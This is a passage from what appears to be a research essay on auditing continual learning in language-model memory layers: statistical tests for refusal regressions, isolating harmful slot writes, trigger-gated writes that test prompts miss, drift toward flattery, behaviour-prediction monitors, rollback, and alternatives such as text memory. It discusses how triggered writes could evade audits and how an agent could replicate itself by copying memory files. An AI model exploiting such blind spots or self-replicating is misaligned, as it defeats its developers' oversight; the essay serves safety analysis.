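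The auditor can reduce this by giving every version the same prompts and comparing the answers prompt by prompt. Some prompts are more likely than others to draw a dangerous answer from any version of the model, and this comparison cancels much of that variation. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) compared many pairs of models and found that the variance of the difference between two models' scores is usually about the same as the variance of one model's score. By that rule, 3,700 prompts would be enough. Two versions that differ in a few slots should agree more often than the pairs Wang studied, so even fewer may be needed. If the writes turned 1% of refusals into dangerous answers and changed nothing else, about 780 prompts would be enough.

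Averaging several answers to each prompt also helps. On a programming test with 164 problems, Wang estimates that combining this averaging with problem-by-problem comparison reduces the smallest detectable difference from 11 percentage points to between 2 and 4. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* advises against lowering the model's randomness setting to get steadier answers, because this can change the behaviour under test and make the scores noisier. Rewording one request twenty times doesn't give twenty independent prompts, so Nadaf treats the prompt as the unit of evidence, however many answers the model gives to it.

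With memory layers, unlike ordinary fine-tuning, the auditor can also reduce the number of prompts by leaving out those on which the model reads no changed slot, since they carry no information about the writes. Suppose only a tenth of dangerous requests lead the model to read a changed slot. A one-point fall overall is then a ten-point fall within that tenth, from 95% to 85%, and detecting it takes about 140 prompts per condition instead of 8,155. If the writes changed slots that the model reads in nearly every conversation, the auditor can leave out very few prompts.

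Testing slots one at a time still takes a lot of computation. Each training step of Gupta and colleagues' method changes 512 slots in a memory layer. Restoring each one separately and running 8,155 prompts each time would require about 4.2 million answers from the model. At a 5% false-alarm rate, it would also wrongly flag about 26 slots.

### When several slots carry the same behaviour

Sparse writing tends to leave many near-copies of the same change in the table, so a test that restores one slot at a time can miss the change. Suppose the model gives in to a complaining user whenever the total push in that direction exceeds 2, and two slots each push by 3. Restoring either slot leaves a push of 3, so the model still gives in and the auditor wrongly clears both. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) proves that this can happen with any number of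 carriers from two up, where adding any one of them flips a decision but removing any one never flips it back.

Now suppose that each slot pushes by only 1.5. Together they exceed 2, but neither does so alone. Restoring either slot stops the behaviour, whereas copying one changed slot into the released table produces nothing. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024), a guide to experiments that swap internal values between two runs of a model, describes both cases and advises a different direction of testing for each. *Navigating by Old Maps* (2026) adds a third, in which every part contributes a share. Applied to slots, the cases look like this:

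| How the slots combine | Restore one slot | Copy one changed slot into the released table |
|---|---|---|
| Either is enough | Behaviour stays | Behaviour appears |
| Both are needed | Behaviour disappears | Nothing happens |
| Their effects add up | Behaviour weakens | Behaviour appears weakly |

An auditor who runs the test in both directions can therefore tell the cases apart. However, later layers can compensate for a missing part, which *The Hydra Effect* calls self-repair. Restoring a slot may then change the answer less than the slot's own contribution would suggest.

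The auditor can also restore slots in groups, halving the group each round. If one slot out of 512 is responsible, nine rounds will find it, using about 73,000 answers, provided every round gives the right result. With an 80% chance of detecting the effect in each round, all nine would succeed only 13% of the time. Raising the chance to 99% per round increases the overall success rate to 91% but requires 2.3 times as many prompts.

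Halving fails when the behaviour has spare copies, because restoring either half of the changes leaves enough copies in the other half to produce it. The auditor should then start from the released table, copy in half of the changes, and keep halving whichever half produces the behaviour. This finds one slot that produces the behaviour by itself. To find the next, the auditor has to leave that slot out and start again, so finding twenty copies would take 180 rounds and about 1.5 million answers.

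Grouping slots by source document avoids much of this. Near-copies of a change usually come from the same training step, so if each step uses one document, restoring all the slots that document changed removes the copies together. Grouping is also more useful to a developer, who would rather know which document taught the behaviour than which of its 500 slots mattered most. But if a later document taught the same thing, the copies will be split between two groups.

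### Triggers that the test prompts miss

Li's writes take effect only from the trigger phrase onwards, so a test set without the phrase would have shown no difference between the old model and the new one. Adding more prompts without it would have made the auditor more confident in the false conclusion that behaviour had not changed.

Suppose a write makes the model comply with any dangerous request that mentions one particular company, and one request in a thousand mentions it. A random sample of 8,155 prompts will include about eight such requests. Complying with all eight would lower the model's refusal rate by only about 0.1 percentage points, far too little for the test to detect.

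The auditor can use the write log to identify the changed slots, search a large store of conversations for ones that make the model read each of them, and build test prompts from those conversations. The audit should then report what share of the changed slots the model read during testing. If the figure is 60%, the audit provides no evidence about the other 40%, whatever the refusal rate. Even if the tests cover every changed slot, they can miss a behaviour that needs two slots the model never reads together on a single test prompt.

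### Many small writes

Each write can pass a test that the combined writes would fail. If each write lowered the refusal rate by 0.01 percentage points, detecting the effect of one write would take about 75 million prompts per condition, yet a hundred writes would lower the rate by a full point. *Tracking the Behavioral Trajectories of Adapting Agents* (2026) encounters the same problem in agents that change by updating instruction files called skills. It scores how much a single update increases an agent's tendency to seek data, but leaves combining the scores into a risk estimate for the whole agent mostly to future work.

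Whether small writes add up depends on what they have in common. Let $s_i(x)$ be the weight that the model gives slot $i$ on text $x$. With the keys and queries fixed, one training step of size $\eta$ on another text $b$, where the gradient is $g_b$, changes the memory's output on $x$ by

$$\Delta y(x) = -\eta \Big(\sum_i s_i(x)\, s_i(b)\Big)\, g_b$$

with the sum running over the slots that the step may change. The sum is zero if the two texts share none of those slots. A thousand writes on unrelated subjects can therefore build up on $x$ only through slots that $x$ shares with them. If their gradients point in different directions, they largely cancel. If all of them push the model towards, say, more agreeable answers, they don't.

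Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, derived a similar expression for ordinary weights and observed the build-up. They trained models on invented biographies and then on new ones. When the answers to the new questions all came from one part of the vocabulary, training moved the model's representations of the old facts in a single shared direction, and the model stopped recalling many of them even though they were still stored. In a pretrained language model, removing one direction from each weight update restored recall of old facts. An auditor could try something similar on a memory table by averaging all the slot changes and subtracting that shared direction from each. If refusals then recovered, many writes had probably been pushing in the same direction, even though no single slot looked suspicious.

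The simplest protection is to compare the current model periodically with the released one, rather than with the previous version. The auditor can save the released model's answers and reuse them, so only the current model has to produce new answers for each check. If the auditor checks after every thousand writes, a slow decline will show up once its total is large enough, even if each step is small.

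This also has drawbacks. At a 5% false-alarm rate, a weekly check would raise two or three false alarms a year for each behaviour it measures. After a real alarm, someone must search up to a thousand writes, or more if the decline began before the last check. They must also decide whether the change is bad, since an assistant that has learned of a drug's side effect should answer some questions differently from the released model.

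### Undoing a write

Once an auditor finds a harmful write, the developer can restore the old values, which take up only about a megabyte for one of Lin and colleagues' 500-slot writes.

A developer cannot cleanly undo a write once later writes have changed the same slots. Suppose a number in a slot starts at 10, a harmful write raises it to 12, and a useful write a week later raises it to 15. Restoring the 10 also removes the useful write. Subtracting the harmful write's 2 gives 13, which keeps the later change, but the developer trained that change on a model that already contained the harmful write. Without the harmful write, the same training might have changed the number by 1 or 4 instead of 3. Setting the number to 13 therefore creates a new model, which needs its own testing.

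This dependence extends to slots that the harmful write never touched. Each training step corrects the errors of the current model, so an earlier write affects what every later step has to correct. The only exact remedy is to restore the table from before the harmful write and repeat all later training without that write. Saved copies of the whole table limit how far back this has to go. A copy after every thousand writes would mean repeating at most a thousand writes. Each copy takes about two gigabytes for Lin's model, but about 390 gigabytes for the Engram tables of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash at 16 bits per parameter.

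Li avoids most of the problem by starting from the same original table each time and computing each user's rows separately. One user's rows then never depend on another's, and the server can drop any user's rows at any time. Sets of rows with different addresses can also share a table, whatever order they are written in, but when two sets need the same row, the later write replaces the earlier one. EngramEdit's separate store has a similar limit, because switching off a change that two edits share removes part of both.

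Rolling back the table doesn't undo anything outside it. If a model gave bad advice for a week, and other copies learned from that text or it is still in the queue for the write-time gate, the behaviour can return. A developer who rolls back the whole week also loses that week's accurate news, which might include the recall of a dangerous drug. The more the model has learned, the more tempted the developer will be to wait for more evidence before rolling back.

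### Testing how a learner develops

All these tests compare fixed versions of a model. In *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories*, Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues (2026) consider it ideal to test a continual learner after every update, but infeasible when a system updates often and learns separately for each user. They propose that evaluators study how a system changes as it learns, both before and after release.

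Before release, evaluators would put copies of the system through long periods of simulated use. They could script the inputs, simulate users who react to the system's answers, or let the system choose its own tasks. At regular intervals, they would pause the learning and run ordinary tests of ability and conduct. The records would show what kinds of behaviour the system can develop. Evaluators would also use the records to train a monitor, a second model that predicts from the system's current state and its next inputs how its behaviour will change. After release, the monitor could warn a developer before a harmful change happened. Bigelow and colleagues have built a predictor of this kind for learning within a single conversation, but predicting the effects of lasting changes to parameters is a much larger problem.

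A memory layer would suit such a trial fairly well, since the copies could share one frozen backbone and differ only in their tables. Twenty simulated histories with fifty pauses each and 8,155 prompts per pause would still require over eight million answers for one behaviour. If all twenty histories end well, the developer can conclude with 95% confidence only that fewer than about 14% of such histories end badly. Lowering that bound to 1% would take about 300 histories that all end well, and the bound would apply only to use that resembles the simulation.

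Pacchiardi and colleagues raise more serious doubts about their own monitors, which rely on the assumption that small differences in a system's state or inputs lead to small differences in its later behaviour. In a chaotic system, small differences grow exponentially, which is why weather forecasts fail beyond a couple of weeks even though the physics is well understood. If the gap between two copies grows by 10% with each update, a gap of 0.001 exceeds 13 after a hundred updates. Users may add to the instability, because the model's answers affect what they say next, which affects what the model learns.

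A learner may also have several attractors, states towards which it drifts from many starting points. Every simulated history might lead to an honest assistant while some rare sequence of inputs leads to a flatterer, and the model may keep flattering once users start to reward it. One or two histories can be enough to reveal chaos or a bad attractor, but ruling them out would require a guarantee about every state the system could reach. Attackers make the problem worse because they can search for sequences that ordinary use would never produce.

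Even in simple learning, the trend at one stage can be a poor guide to what follows. When Palit and colleagues trained their models on new biographies, recall of one set of old facts collapsed, partly recovered although the models never saw those facts again, and then slowly declined. Extrapolating would have predicted a permanent loss from the first stage and a full recovery from the second.

Pacchiardi and colleagues do not know how common such behaviour is in real continual learners, and they recommend measuring it in today's systems, which already keep notes and memories between conversations. They also suggest designing learners that are easier to predict. Learning could stop once a system has accumulated more experience than the monitor can reliably forecast, and an automatic circuit breaker could pause or roll back learning when predictions start to fail.

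They also suggest a contractive update rule, which makes differences between copies shrink over time. For a memory table, the developer could move every slot 1% of the way back to its release value before each write. Two copies that received the same writes would then grow more alike, as long as the writes did not depend on what the tables already held. But the rule would also weaken everything the model had learned, and a fact written once would lose half its strength after 69 updates.

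## What does a facts-only limit cost, and what are the alternatives?

A developer who admits only facts into memory layers gives up using them to teach a model skills, and facts are the kind of knowledge for which a model least needs these layers. Retrieval can already supply facts by searching a store of documents for relevant passages and putting them into the model's prompt. Lin and colleagues tested sparse memory finetuning only on facts, and they acknowledge that retrieval is the natural way to handle such tasks today. Their longer-term aim is for models to learn skills such as coding from experience. They see no clear way for retrieval to provide this, because it is hard to look up the right passage for a reasoning problem.

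### What the model could no longer learn

A facts-only limit would still let through some lessons from experience. Suppose a coding agent wastes an hour because a project's tests fail whenever the database is off. A gate could admit "This project's tests need a running database", which anyone can check, and the agent could avoid repeating the mistake. But an experienced programmer also develops a sense of which part of a program to suspect first, and a list of checkable statements would convey little of that.

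Nobody knows how large the remaining loss is, because there seems to be no published test of sparse memory finetuning on coding experience or feedback. On the medical exam, the method gained less than half as much as full fine-tuning. If slots turn out to hold skills poorly, little would be lost by forbidding that use.

Jessy Lin, the first author of the sparse memory finetuning paper, has since co-founded a start-up called Engram, which shares its name with DeepSeek's module. In *Memory and Continual Learning*, a Sequoia Capital podcast interview, she rejects the distinction between facts and skills and says the start-up's training methods treat them alike. She argues that a model without basic facts can't get far in its thinking, because it needs to recall them to take the next step. If so, a facts-only memory could improve a model's reasoning too. Her argument is weaker as an objection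 to a facts-only limit, since a developer can still restrict training to statements of fact, even if some of them also change behaviour.

### Combining facts stored in weights

Lin argues for putting knowledge into weights because a model can then make connections nobody asked for. For example, an employee who hears about a colleague's research may remember a related project, whereas a search finds only what someone searches for. Her co-founder Dan Biderman adds that the main difficulty with retrieval is knowing what to look for.

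EngramEdit's results on MQuAKE, a set of questions that require several edited facts, are the best available evidence on combining facts held in slots. In one example from Cai and colleagues, the edits make Fernando Santos a British citizen and Emmerson Mnangagwa the United Kingdom's head of state. The model must name the head of state of the country Santos is a citizen of.

| Facts to combine | Cases | EngramEdit, direct answer | EngramEdit, written reasoning | Best other method, written reasoning |
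|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1,135 | 9.5% | 36.9% | 12.6% |
| 3 | 1,136 | 2.8% | 20.1% | 4.6% |
| 4 | 729 | 5.5% | 15.1% | 9.7% |

Accuracy with written reasoning falls about as fast as it would if each step succeeded 61% of the time, which would give 37% for two steps, 23% for three and 14% for four. The scoring was generous because a case counted as correct if the model correctly answered any one of several wordings of the question. However, the model had only 128 tokens for its reasoning and answer, which made the test stricter.

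All the rival methods in this comparison also edit parameters, and none uses retrieval. Two of them fine-tune the n-gram memory, and with written reasoning they combined two facts correctly in only 8.3% and 4.3% of cases, compared with 12.6% for ordinary fine-tuning of other weights. EngramEdit's advantage therefore comes from how it writes the facts, not from n-gram memory itself, and the results don't show whether its facts combine better than facts in a document. The results without written reasoning even weaken Lin's argument. EngramEdit did about as well there as ordinary fine-tuning, which scored 7.9%, 2.1% and 7.8%. The gain appears when the model writes out an intermediate name and so reads the slots for the next fact, much like running a search. Unprompted connections would depend on combining facts without writing out the steps, which is where the edited model did worst. A fairer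 test would give an unedited model the same 3,000 cases, with the new facts in a searchable file.

Using fewer tokens may be a better reason to store facts in slots. Biderman says that a trained model can answer some questions about a company in 100 tokens, while the best frontier models would use 100,000 because they have to search and reread files. These figures are a founder's illustration, not a published measurement, and his examples are questions about teams and priorities that no single document answers. But if even a small part of the saving is real, a facts-only memory could be worth having even where retrieval answers equally well.

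### Memories kept as text

The main alternative is to leave all the weights unchanged and let the model keep written notes. People can read, correct and delete these notes, which makes it possible to allow more than facts in them.

According to *Memory is here*, from the legal AI company Harvey, the company's assistant saves a memory when a user asks it to, or when a prompt reveals a preference, such as wanting every summary to start with the main point. A card then shows exactly what the assistant saved. Users can edit, search or delete their memories or turn the feature off, and administrators decide whether their workspace has it. A facts-only gate would reject the preference about summaries because it is an instruction, but Harvey can accept it more safely because the person it affects can see it.

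Memories are harder to keep readable as they grow. Biderman expects each person to generate tens of millions of tokens a day before long. If an assistant kept 1% of 10 million daily tokens as notes, a person would need about five hours a day to read them, so other models would have to do most of the checking. The notes may also become harder to read. In *Prosaic Continual Learning*, HunterJay suggests training models to write useful memories and penalising long ones, but warns that this could produce very dense text. Even a clear note can influence an answer without the model mentioning it.

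Storing memories as text also increases the risk that an agent will replicate itself. If everything it has learned is in ordinary files, it can copy them and start another agent with the same personality without stealing any weights. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* raises this possibility but considers opaque memories shared between many copies of a model the greater worry.

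Another limit is how much a model can read at once. Epoch AI's *The huge potential implications of long context inference* estimates that a million tokens can hold at most half an hour of computer work recorded as screenshots, and that eight months would take 10 billion. If text and audio are enough to represent the work, about 40 million tokens might cover several months. Summaries use far fewer tokens but leave things out. HunterJay thinks long prompts, good summaries and detailed documentation could together substitute for on-the-job learning without any breakthrough in updating weights.

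### Byrnes's argument for changing weights

Steven Byrnes disagrees, at least about what he calls open-ended learning, in which an AI invents new fields and then builds further fields on them. In the discussion below *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn*, he imagines training a language model on text with every trace of linear algebra removed, then putting linear algebra textbooks into its prompt. He predicts that the model could not solve difficult problems that go beyond the textbooks.

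He reasons that the concepts depend on one another. A student can't understand eigenvectors before matrix multiplication, or matrix multiplication before matrices. While a transformer computes a token, later layers can't pass results back to earlier ones, so the number of layers limits how many new concepts the model can build on one another before it has to produce the token.

He thinks written notes don't solve this. The model reads its notes with the same weights that couldn't make sense of the textbook, so the notes are no easier for it to understand. A human student can use her notes because her brain changed as she studied.

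One commenter in the discussion argues that notes could do more than this. A model with $L$ layers that writes $T$ tokens can take up to $T \times L$ sequential steps instead of $L$, because each token it writes goes back in at the first layer. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results, might teach it to write explanations that its own early layers can use quickly. The model also keeps internal results from text it has already read, and these could then stand in for updated weights. The weak point is that what the last layer works out reaches the first layer only through the chosen token, which carries at most 17 bits if the vocabulary has 128,000 entries. The commenter agrees that models of the time were bad at this kind of learning, but suspects that AI could automate AI research without it, since pre-training already covers most of the concepts.

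As far as Byrnes knew, nobody had run the experiment. He also cites weaknesses of the models available at the time, which newer models may not share.

Even if Byrnes is right, his argument counts more against freezing the backbone than against admitting only facts. A linear algebra textbook is mostly checkable statements, so a facts-only gate would admit most of it. It is less clear whether slots can hold what a student gains from reading it. An entry for "eigenvector" in an early memory layer might give the model a ready-made representation of the concept, as DeepSeek's tables seem to do for familiar names, and save it several layers of work. But using eigenvectors in a new proof takes more than recognising the word, and the frozen backbone would have to supply the rest.

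### Text first, weights later

A developer can use both text and weights. *RADE* (Abbas, Hassani and Awad, 2026), a framework for running language models safely, proposes that new information go first into a memory outside the model, where people can correct or delete it. The developer watches how the model uses this information and trains only what proves stable into the weights. It does this less often than it updates the memory, and uses regression tests to check that earlier behaviour still holds. Between the two stages, the framework places rules on who may write to the memory, where each entry came from and when it expires. The idea comes from a theory of how brains combine fast learning of events with slow learning of general knowledge.

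For each update, Abbas and colleagues would measure how often the system's decision changes:

$$D = \Pr_x\big[g_{\text{old}}(x) \neq g_{\text{new}}(x)\big]$$

Here $g$ is the type of outcome for request $x$, such as answering, declining or passing the request to a person. Suppose a developer tests a model on the same 10,000 requests before and after an update, and the updated model answers 100 dangerous requests that it used to refuse and refuses 100 others that it used to answer. The refusal rate stays the same, but $D$ is 2%, and the developer knows which 200 requests to look at. $D$ can't detect an answer that becomes more flattering or less accurate, because the outcome is still an answer.

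The design suits memory layers well. A fact that turns out to be wrong or soon goes out of date might never reach a slot, and each changed slot would have a corresponding readable entry. However, a stable lesson can still be harmful. The lesson that people who object to CodeBot's refusals are usually honest would come up every day and keep fitting the evidence, so it would be among the first to qualify. The paper is also conceptual and reports no experiments.

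*Learning, Fast and Slow*, an ICML paper, provides some evidence for dividing the work this way. Fast-Slow Training, its method, uses written feedback to improve a model's prompt, which takes up what is specific to the task, while reinforcement learning changes the weights more slowly. On reasoning tasks, the method needed as little as a third of the training samples required by reinforcement learning alone. The model's outputs also diverged up to 70% less from the original model's, as measured by KL divergence. These are best-case figures, and staying close to the original on average doesn't guarantee that a model has kept its values. But they suggest that putting part of the learning into text need not slow learning.

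Periodic retraining delays updates even longer. The developer collects records of the model's work, adds the useful ones to the training data for the next version, and tests that version before release. *Continual Learning is not Continual Midtraining* gives the hypothetical example of Anthropic doing this every month with successful sessions of its coding agent, Claude Code. Safety training and testing can then come last again. But a lesson can take up to a month to reach the model, and everyone has to share the same model. Lin points out that much of what people want a model to learn is private or conflicts with what someone else wants.

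### Repeating character training

A developer could keep restoring a model's character instead of restricting what it learns. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* suggests that companies might require a small amount of character training each day before putting the model back into service. This training teaches a model the values and manner its developer intends.

A simple model shows what this could achieve. Suppose that each day's learning lowers the refusal rate by $d$ percentage points, and each night's training recovers a fraction $r$ of the total shortfall. If the shortfall after training on night $t$ is $x_t$, then

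$$x_{t+1} = (1-r)(x_t + d), \qquad \text{which settles at} \qquad x^{*} = \frac{d\,(1-r)}{r}$$

With $d$ at 0.1 and $r$ at 0.2, the shortfall levels off at 0.4 points after each night's training and 0.5 by the end of each day. Without the training, it would pass 36 points within a year. For a trait that the nightly training doesn't cover, $r$ is zero and the drift continues.

The training also has to change some parameters. If it changes the slots, they no longer hold only facts, as with rehearsed refusals. If it changes the backbone, the developer loses the fixed part of the model that the earlier safety tests relied on. Either way, the developer has a new model to test every day. The same post expresses hope that a model able to learn quickly on the job could also be corrected quickly when it misbehaves, but also uncertainty about whether methods that work for skills will work for values.

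### The options side by side

| Option | What it can learn | How readable it is | How reversible it is | What it costs to check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facts-only memory layer | Checkable statements, including some practical lessons | The admitted sentences are readable, the slot values are not | Restoring every slot brings back the tested model, but removing one old write is difficult | Screening every statement, plus regular behavioural tests |
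| Unrestricted memory layer | Facts, preferences and perhaps skills | A log can point to whole conversations, which don't show what the model learned from them | The same as for a facts-only layer | More behavioural tests, because many lessons have no truth to verify |
| Text memory | Facts, preferences and whatever skills written advice can convey | High while the notes are short and plain | An entry is easy to edit or delete, unless an agent has copied it | Scanning the notes, plus tests with the notes loaded |
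| Periodic retraining | Anything that training can teach, but late and for everyone at once | The data are readable, the weights are not | Returning to the previous version is easy, but removing one lesson means retraining | A full set of tests for each version and few between versions |

A developer could combine several of these alternatives, keeping preferences and working methods in text, putting stable and heavily used facts in memory slots, and leaving deeper skills for the next full version of the model. The memory layer would then mainly reduce the need to reread documents, and a facts-only rule would do little to limit that modest role. Similar work is already under way without the rule. According to AI Engineer's *Enterprise AI memory and agent infrastructure*, Lin's start-up is working with Harvey on agents that use knowledge stored in parameters, structured notes and document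 search together.

### Who would accept the limit?

Companies that sell continual learning have little reason to stop at facts. Biderman says his company uses as few rules as possible about what to train on. He compares its models to people, who see a lot of rubbish on TikTok without starting to behave badly. Lin says customers want models to learn things like a brand's visual style, a workflow or a particular way of writing. Investors are backing this approach too. General Catalyst's *Our Investment in Engram* (2026) describes the founders' shared belief that AI is held back by memory, not reasoning power. As of December 2026, no leading laboratory appears to have committed to letting released models add only facts to their weights.

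A developer that adopted the limit alone would therefore risk losing customers to rivals whose models improve at their jobs. The strength of this pressure depends on how much better those rivals' models become. If text memories and regular new versions are enough for most office work, which *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* considers plausible, developers will lose little by accepting the limit. If not, companies may follow open-source developers in releasing models that learn freely. If that pressure doesn't arise, the post considers it plausible, though uncertain, that companies will keep such models mostly for internal use and a few trusted partners, and release frequent, tested snapshots to everyone else. The public would then get safer products, while the least restricted models worked inside the companies, perhaps on AI research.

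Customers can impose some limits. A law firm can refuse to buy an assistant that doesn't show what it has stored, and Harvey advertises its controls as a requirement of legal work. Regulators could set similar conditions in fields such as medicine. Abbas and colleagues argue that a company shouldn't decide alone which risks are acceptable, because looser limits make more of its products look fit for release.

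None of this works well for models with open weights. A write-time gate is a separate program that runs alongside the model, so anyone who downloads the weights can leave it out. A licence could forbid that, but the original developer couldn't see what happens on other people's computers. Open models are also the easiest for a company like Lin's to use, because its methods need direct access to the weights. So some of the businesses most interested in teaching models new skills will be using models whose original developers can't practically enforce a facts-only limit.
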